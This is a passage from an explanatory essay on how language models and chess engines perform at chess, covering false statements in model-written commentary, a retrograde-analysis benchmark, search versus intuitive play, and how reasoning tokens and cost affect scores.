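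They also found that GPT-5's mistakes sometimes included putting a knight on the wrong square or identifying pieces that were not there. Giving two weaker models a written list of the pieces raised their overall scores, from 24.1 to 31.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.5 to 23.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reading the FEN was therefore part of the difficulty, at least for 2025 models.

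### False statements in chess commentary

In *Hallucinations on the Board* (August 2026), Hebbar, Oh and colleagues asked six models to explain 325 moves to a club player, as a chess teacher would. The models wrote their own commentary instead of choosing from a set of answers. The moves came from a textbook, top-level tournament games, and positions where people are likely to make mistakes.

GPT-5.4 then split each commentary into small statements and checked them with more than 15 chess tools, including Stockfish. One commentary praised a queen move to e4 because it put the queen in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn blocked the e-file.

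For 125 of the moves, Hebbar and colleagues also had a list of the ideas that human experts had mentioned, and they measured how many of these each model covered. Four of the models wrote commentary both with and without access to chess tools:

| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
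| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Gemini's coverage fell with tools because it used up its allowance of tool calls on 25 of the 125 positions and wrote nothing.

Even a 10 percent error rate makes commentary unreliable. If errors are independent, a commentary with ten checkable statements has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At GPT-5.4's error rate, the chance is 92 percent.

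The true error rates may be higher. Four players rated 1800 to 2200 on Lichess checked a sample of 50 claims. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on 83 to 94 percent of the claims it had marked false, but on only 14 to 57 percent of those it had marked true. However, it had marked only 15 of the claims true, and the study counted "mostly correct" as incorrect.

The models were worst at noticing bad moves. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Hebbar and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed bad moves and good moves wrongly criticised. Without tools, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5, which a model would get by catching 3 of the 41 bad moves and criticising 4 good ones. With Stockfish available, GPT-5.4 scored 97.6, which mostly shows that it can report an engine's evaluation.

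Some of this may reflect politeness rather than a lack of chess knowledge. A model asked to explain a move as a teacher may respond as if the move deserves an explanation. Asking directly whether the move was a mistake would help separate the two causes.

Fluent commentary is therefore poor evidence that a model understands a position, and it can also mislead a model that grades it. Hebbar and colleagues had a language model grade 451 commentaries in which at least half the statements were false, using an older method that relies mainly on the grader's own reading. The model gave a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

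Accurate description and good play may still be related. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest false statements without tools and had the highest ChessBench rating in July, well above GPT-5.4's. Two models are too few to establish a link, but it would make sense, since both tasks require knowing where the pieces are and what they threaten.

### Reconstructing a game from its last position

Pricope's RetroChessBench, from October 2026, uses the ordinary rules of chess and tests whether a model can work out how a game reached a given position. Seven of the 12 tasks require a complete game that reaches the position in an exact number of moves. Four require the only possible final moves, and one requires both possible last moves. The problems come from *StrateGems*, a magazine for composed chess problems.

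GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, tried each task twice without tools and twice with the ability to write and run code. It gave the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without code and 6 of 24 with it. When it found the right final moves, it often could not show that they were the only ones. With code, it showed this in one of four correct answers.

In one task, it wrongly said that a king could not have moved from a certain square because the enemy queen attacked that square. A king may start its turn in check, as long as it moves out of it. In another task, it reached the position in 47 single moves and wrongly said the required 45 were impossible because a pawn blocked a bishop's path. The bishop could have passed before the pawn got there.

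The scores understate Astra's ability because Pricope chose most of the tasks after seeing the model fail. An earlier stage was a fairer test. Pricope gave Astra 58 problems twice each, without code, and it solved 11 of them both times.

Pricope suspects that models have had little chance to learn the method because few worked explanations of such problems exist online. This fits the finding that models do best on what people write about most, but Pricope did not measure how much of this writing Astra had seen. As a fair test, Pricope proposes training one copy of a model on full explanations and another on bare answers, then giving both new problems.

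It is also unclear how well people would do on these problems. ChessBench rated Astra at 1531 at the high setting, and a club player of about that strength would probably solve few of them, since composers design them to be hard even for specialists. Astra's failures show that skill at choosing the next move does not automatically carry over to reasoning about earlier moves, but that is probably true of most human players too.

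## Looking ahead and playing at sight

The models that broke the rules so often on random boards were running at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it could write more before answering, so a chess test partly measures how much work goes into each move. That work can be a search through future moves and replies. Intuitive play instead means choosing a move at a glance. Chess players and most chess programs do both.

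### How search works

By the usual estimate, a player in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves. The opponent has about 35 replies to each, so the number of possible lines grows about 35-fold with every half-move (a move by one side). Looking four half-moves ahead means 35⁴, or about 1.5 million lines, and looking eight ahead means more than 2 trillion. A chess program scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

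The program can skip most of these lines. Suppose it has found that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead after Black's best reply. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. Black's other 34 replies to B no longer matter, because Black can already make B worse for White than A. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning, and it gives the same answer as the full search.

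The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Had it started with B, it would have had nothing to compare B with, and it would have had to check all 35 replies. The saving is greatest when the program always looks at the best move first. It then has to establish two things about a search of four half-moves:

- White can get at least a certain result. This takes one White move at each turn against every Black reply, or 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 lines.
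- White cannot get more than that. This takes every White move against one good Black reply, or 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 = 1,225 lines.

One line belongs to both sets, so the minimum is

35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 lines

instead of 1,500,625. By the same reasoning, looking eight half-moves ahead takes at least 3 million lines. At its best, then, pruning lets a program look nearly twice as far ahead for the same work.

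No program can order moves perfectly, since that would require already knowing the best ones. But a good guess gets much of the benefit, so good intuition reduces the amount of search needed. Leela Chess Zero depends even more heavily on good guesses. Its neural network suggests likely moves and estimates who is winning. In each simulation, the program follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update the scores of the moves that led there. According to *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), AlphaZero uses about 10,000 simulations a move, while traditional engines examine up to millions of positions.

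More search makes a program stronger, but the gains shrink as the search grows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine rated 1,658 when it simply played its network's first choice, and 3,251 when it used the same network and ran 100,000 searches a move. Each tenfold increase in searches added about 320 points on average, but the last added only 137. A 137-point lead still gives an expected score of 69 percent.

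### A network that plays without search

A well-trained network can play strongly without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes the best-known example, from Google DeepMind. Researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous Stockfish analysis. They then trained transformers on these scores, the largest with 270 million parameters.

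For each legal move in a position, the network estimates the chance of winning after that move. It plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining any replies. Stockfish did the looking ahead before the game, when it scored the training moves, and the network learned to approximate those scores. The network does more than recall positions, since it solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles although only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

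The network's rating in blitz games on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. In won positions, the network rates many moves as equally good, so it sometimes plays aimlessly. People tend to resign in such positions, while programs play on. People on Lichess also rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

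The network also had limited help from the chess engine Stockfish. When it rated each of its five best moves as more than 99 percent winning, and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning, the network played Stockfish's choice among them.

A tournament that the researchers ran between programs gives a fairer comparison, because all the ratings come from the same games:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
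|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

Running 400 simulations a move added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. DeepMind's network was rated 412 points below Stockfish, the engine that had supplied its training scores, so its expected score against Stockfish was about 9 percent.

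Leela's network was already stronger than DeepMind's without search, and researchers have since made further gains. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched DeepMind's network with a thirtieth of the computation by changing how the network represents relations between squares. Leela's developers adopted this design, called Chessformer. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that it raised the full engine's rating by more than 100 points. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe Leela's version as the strongest searchless network.

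Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The claim that they play at that level rests on online blitz games and games between engines. Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

They also found that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at winning games. When they trained a copy of Leela's network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 rating points, enough that the Elo formula predicts it would score about 18 percent against the original. Training a language model on puzzles might have the same effect, so a higher puzzle score need not mean stronger play.

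Even a network that plays without search may look ahead internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one Leela network represents future moves in its intermediate calculations. They also cite work showing that such a network often finds a winning move in its middle layers, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that adding a search of 2,048 positions to one such network let it solve 99.1 percent of the puzzles whose solutions it had "forgotten" in this way.

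Intuition and search are therefore harder to tell apart in a network than the words suggest. They still differ in practice, because one pass through a network takes the same amount of computation in every position, whereas a search can use more when the position is hard.

### Search inside and outside a language model

Schultz and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tried two ways of adding search to a language model. Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini, but they trained it only on written records of board games, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position a move leads to.

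In external search, a separate program builds the tree of moves and calls the model whenever it needs a new position scored. The model's estimated rating rose steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 50 rating points on average. Stockfish at full strength, with two seconds a move, was rated 3474. Schultz and colleagues tied this scale to engines' blitz ratings, although their own system was too slow to play blitz. Its rating of 3209 therefore measures its strength without a time limit, on a scale based on blitz games.

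In internal search, the model writes out its candidate moves, the positions they lead to and the best replies, then chooses a move, all in a single reply. Schultz and colleagues taught it to do this by converting search trees, with scores from an engine, into text. In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 best. After extending its three best lines by one step, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It played better when it wrote longer searches. However, the researchers stopped these games once either side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes shuffled its pieces in won positions.

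The model also chose a legal move on 99.6 percent of randomly generated boards, much like the chess-only network that Mészáros and colleagues trained. GPT-5 usually broke the rules on this kind of board when it did little reasoning.

A general-purpose model that writes before it answers is also searching in its own text, but it may not have been taught to do so efficiently. Even at ten tokens per line, the 2,449 lines of a perfectly pruned search four half-moves deep would take about 24,500 tokens. The model therefore has to choose a few lines to examine, and how well it chooses depends on its intuition.

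### Training in place of search

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by training its network for longer or by letting it search more during the game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the tradeoff between the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and tested some of them with searches of different sizes. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth as much computation in search.

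At that rate, a network that needs to search 450 positions a move would need only 30 with ten times the training, and 2 with a hundred times. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation during the game than in training. Jones reasoned that a search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise.

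The rate in chess may well be different, since Hex has simpler rules and Jones used boards no larger than 9 × 9. But the exchange clearly exists in chess, where DeepMind's large network without search was only 171 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

Two systems may reach the same chess rating in different ways, one mostly by storing knowledge and the other mostly by working things out during the game. The rating doesn't show which, so it is harder to interpret as a sign of anything other than chess skill. The difference loosely resembles the one psychologists draw between acquired knowledge and fluid reasoning.

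### What GPT-5's reasoning tokens bought

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal and at moderate reasoning effort on their common openings, random-move positions and random placements. The table shows the average centipawn loss at both settings, and the tokens GPT-5 used at moderate effort. Some of the losses are calculated from the averages and percentages that the researchers published:

| Positions | Tokens per move | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction |
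|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 3,426 | 51 | 12 | 77% |
| Random moves | 11,800 | 493 | 72 | 85% |
| Random placements | 16,953 | 846 | 299 | 65% |

Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens. The reduction per thousand tokens was 22.5 percent in common openings, 7.2 percent in random-move positions and 3.8 percent in random placements. They concluded that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation and adds little ability to handle new situations.

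That measure almost guarantees the result. No reduction can exceed 100 percent, so a model that used 16,953 tokens could not score above 5.9 percent per thousand tokens, even if it played every random placement perfectly. It would still look far less efficient than the model that scored 22.5 percent in the openings.

A fairer way to measure the relative benefit is to assume that each thousand tokens removes a fixed share of the remaining loss. The shares are then about 35, 15 and 6 percent. They still decline, so GPT-5 does get a smaller proportional benefit from each token in unfamiliar positions.

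In absolute terms, the order reverses. Dividing the centipawns saved by the thousands of tokens used gives:

| Positions | Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Common openings | 12 |
| Random moves | 36 |
| Random placements | 32 |

By this measure, a token of reasoning is worth almost three times as much on a random board as in a familiar opening.

The absolute measure is biased too, toward random placements, because GPT-5 had more than 800 centipawns to save there and only 51 in the openings. It also depends on the 1,000-centipawn penalty for an illegal move. Pleiss and colleagues asked for each move in two notations. In the second, reasoning cut illegal moves on random placements from 65.0 to 12.4 percent, and the reduction in penalties accounts for 526 of the 551 centipawns it saved. If the penalty were 500 centipawns, the advantage on random placements would shrink but remain,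 with reasoning saving about 17 centipawns per thousand tokens there and 9 in the openings.

Looking only at legal moves gives yet another picture. In the same set of results, reasoning cut the loss by 65 percent in common openings, 76 percent in random-move positions and 65 percent on random placements. (This is not a clean comparison, since GPT-5 played legally in many more of the random placements at the higher setting.)

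The conclusion about memorisation therefore goes beyond the evidence. If reasoning mostly amplified what a model remembers, it should help least in unfamiliar positions. Yet GPT-5 made its largest proportional improvement in the random-move positions, none of which appear in the database of games between strong players, and it stopped making illegal moves in them.

A narrower claim still holds. GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on random boards as in the openings, yet lost 25 times as many centipawns per move. Some of that gap must come from the positions, which were not equally hard even for Leela.

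The study tested only two effort settings, so it cannot show how much another thousand tokens would help. Its figures are averages over all the tokens GPT-5 wrote, and the first thousand may have helped more than the last.

### More effort and more copies

Kolasani and colleagues tested some models at three effort settings in LLM CHESS, which makes the returns easier to follow. These are the results for o4-mini:

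| Effort | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Score against the random mover | Score against the weakest engine level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 680 | $0.53 | 70.9% | 30.3% |
| Medium | 2,156 | $1.11 | 84.3% | 53.8% |
| High | 5,695 | $2.71 | 96.1% | 61.1% |

Against the engine, raising effort from low to medium tripled the tokens and added about 170 rating points under the Elo formula. Going from medium to high multiplied the tokens by 2.6 and added about 50 points. Each score comes from 27 to 40 games, so the second gain could easily be luck.

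It may not even be a gain. At high effort, o4-mini failed to answer within ten minutes in 6 of its 33 games against the weakest level. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted timeouts against the engine as losses, but their table lists only 27 games for this setting, which is the number without the timeouts. Counting the six as losses would lower the score from 61 to 50 percent, slightly below the score at medium effort. More time did not solve the problem. Against the next engine level, 8 of 30 games timed out with the usual limit, 7 of 29 with a limit of 20 minutes, and 4 of 6 with a limit of an hour. The researchers suspect that some positions trigger a fault in the models or in OpenAI's servers. (None of o3's games at low effort timed out, so time limits cannot explain its uneven results against the different engine levels.)

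Another way to use more computation is to run several copies of a model at once. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort each propose an action, and one copy at medium effort combine the proposals. Against the weakest engine level, the group with three copies did slightly better than a single o4-mini at medium effort, and the group with five did slightly worse. The differences were so small that the researchers saw no real benefit from adding copies.

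At the average prices in the table, three low-effort copies and one medium-effort copy cost about $2.69 a game, almost the same as one high-effort copy. Copies of the same model probably tend to overlook the same replies, and a model that combines their suggestions can choose well only if one of the copies has noticed the danger. A single copy that writes for longer can follow a line further than any of them did. The experiment did not test this explanation, and about 30 games per group is too few to detect a modest benefit.

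### The price of a game

Developers charge for reasoning tokens as output. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its list price was $10 per million output tokens. At 11,800 tokens a move, a 40-move game uses 472,000 tokens and costs $4.72. Familiar openings need fewer tokens, so if the first ten moves took 3,426 tokens each, the game would cost about $3.88.

Price is a poor measure of how much a model reasoned, because prices per token vary so much. In LLM CHESS, o1 at medium effort used 3,309 tokens a move and cost $19.57 a game, while o4-mini at high effort used 5,695 tokens a move and cost a seventh as much per game.

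A chess engine is much cheaper. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* takes less than five seconds to run its 100,000 searches per move on a consumer graphics card, so 40 moves take less than 200 seconds. Assuming the card rents for 50 cents an hour, the game would cost less than 3 cents, about 1/170 of the cost of GPT-5's. The engine is rated 3,251, about 1,000 points above the 2,243 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held on the leaderboard of Lichess Classical ratings, although the two scales differ.

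The gap is expected, since the engine's network only evaluates chess positions, while every token from GPT-5 passes through a far larger network that can also write code. The amounts still matter to test designers. Epoch AI allows a million tokens per puzzle, so a single move could cost up to $10 at GPT-5's launch price.

### Fast and slow chess in people

Psychologists have used fast games to estimate how much of chess skill is recognition and how much is search. In blitz, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, which leaves little time to calculate. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' results in blitz tournaments with their ordinary ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although the players had less than 5 percent of the usual time.

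The correlation between performance in slow and fast chess is strong evidence that whatever makes a player good at one also makes the player good at the other. It is weaker evidence that search matters little, because the correlation would be the same whether blitz made every player 300 points weaker or no weaker at all. Strong players may also search well in the few seconds available.

Later work supports a larger role for calculation. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, studied games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. They found that differences in rating predicted results less well as time limits became shorter. If strong players' advantage came mainly from quick recognition, shorter time limits should have reduced it less. The researchers concluded that slow processes matter at least as much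 to strong players as to weak ones.

Blitz results are therefore a good substitute for slow-game results in ranking human players, probably because the same years of study and play build the abilities to look ahead and to play at sight. The two abilities need not be linked in machines, because a developer can run a network with 100,000 searches or with none.

Effort settings can change which of two models scores higher. Against the weakest engine level in LLM CHESS, o4-mini outscored o3-mini at low effort (30.3 to 10.6 percent) and at medium effort (53.8 to 39.5). At high effort, o3-mini scored higher, 67.7 to 61.1. That difference is within the margin of error, but o4-mini no longer had the large lead it held at low effort.

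### What a score measures at each budget

Chess ratings are specific to the thinking time allowed. FIDE keeps separate lists for slow, rapid and blitz chess, and the engine ratings in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, apply to games at 40 moves in 15 minutes. A language model's chess score should likewise be reported with its effort setting, the tokens it used and any time limit. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the model plays badly or only that its thinking was limited.

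Each budget also measures something different:

| Setting | What a high score mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| A network with no search, or a model with minimal reasoning | Judgement acquired in training |
| The same limit on tokens or searches for every system | How well each system uses limited computation |
| A large token budget, no tools | Ability to work out lines in text and keep track of the board for a long time |
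| A network inside a search program | The network's judgement and the size of the search together |
| Blitz games between people | Recognition, with some quick calculation |

Unfamiliar positions and a large token budget best test a model's ability to solve new problems. Minimal reasoning on familiar openings is close to a test of stored knowledge. GPT-5 lost 51 centipawns a move in that test and 299 on random boards with moderate reasoning effort, and neither figure can substitute for the other.

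A better test would run each model at several budgets and publish the full curve of scores. The score at the smallest budget would show how well the model plays at sight, and the slope would show how much it gains from looking ahead. Two models with the same score at one budget could differ in how much they rely on looking ahead.
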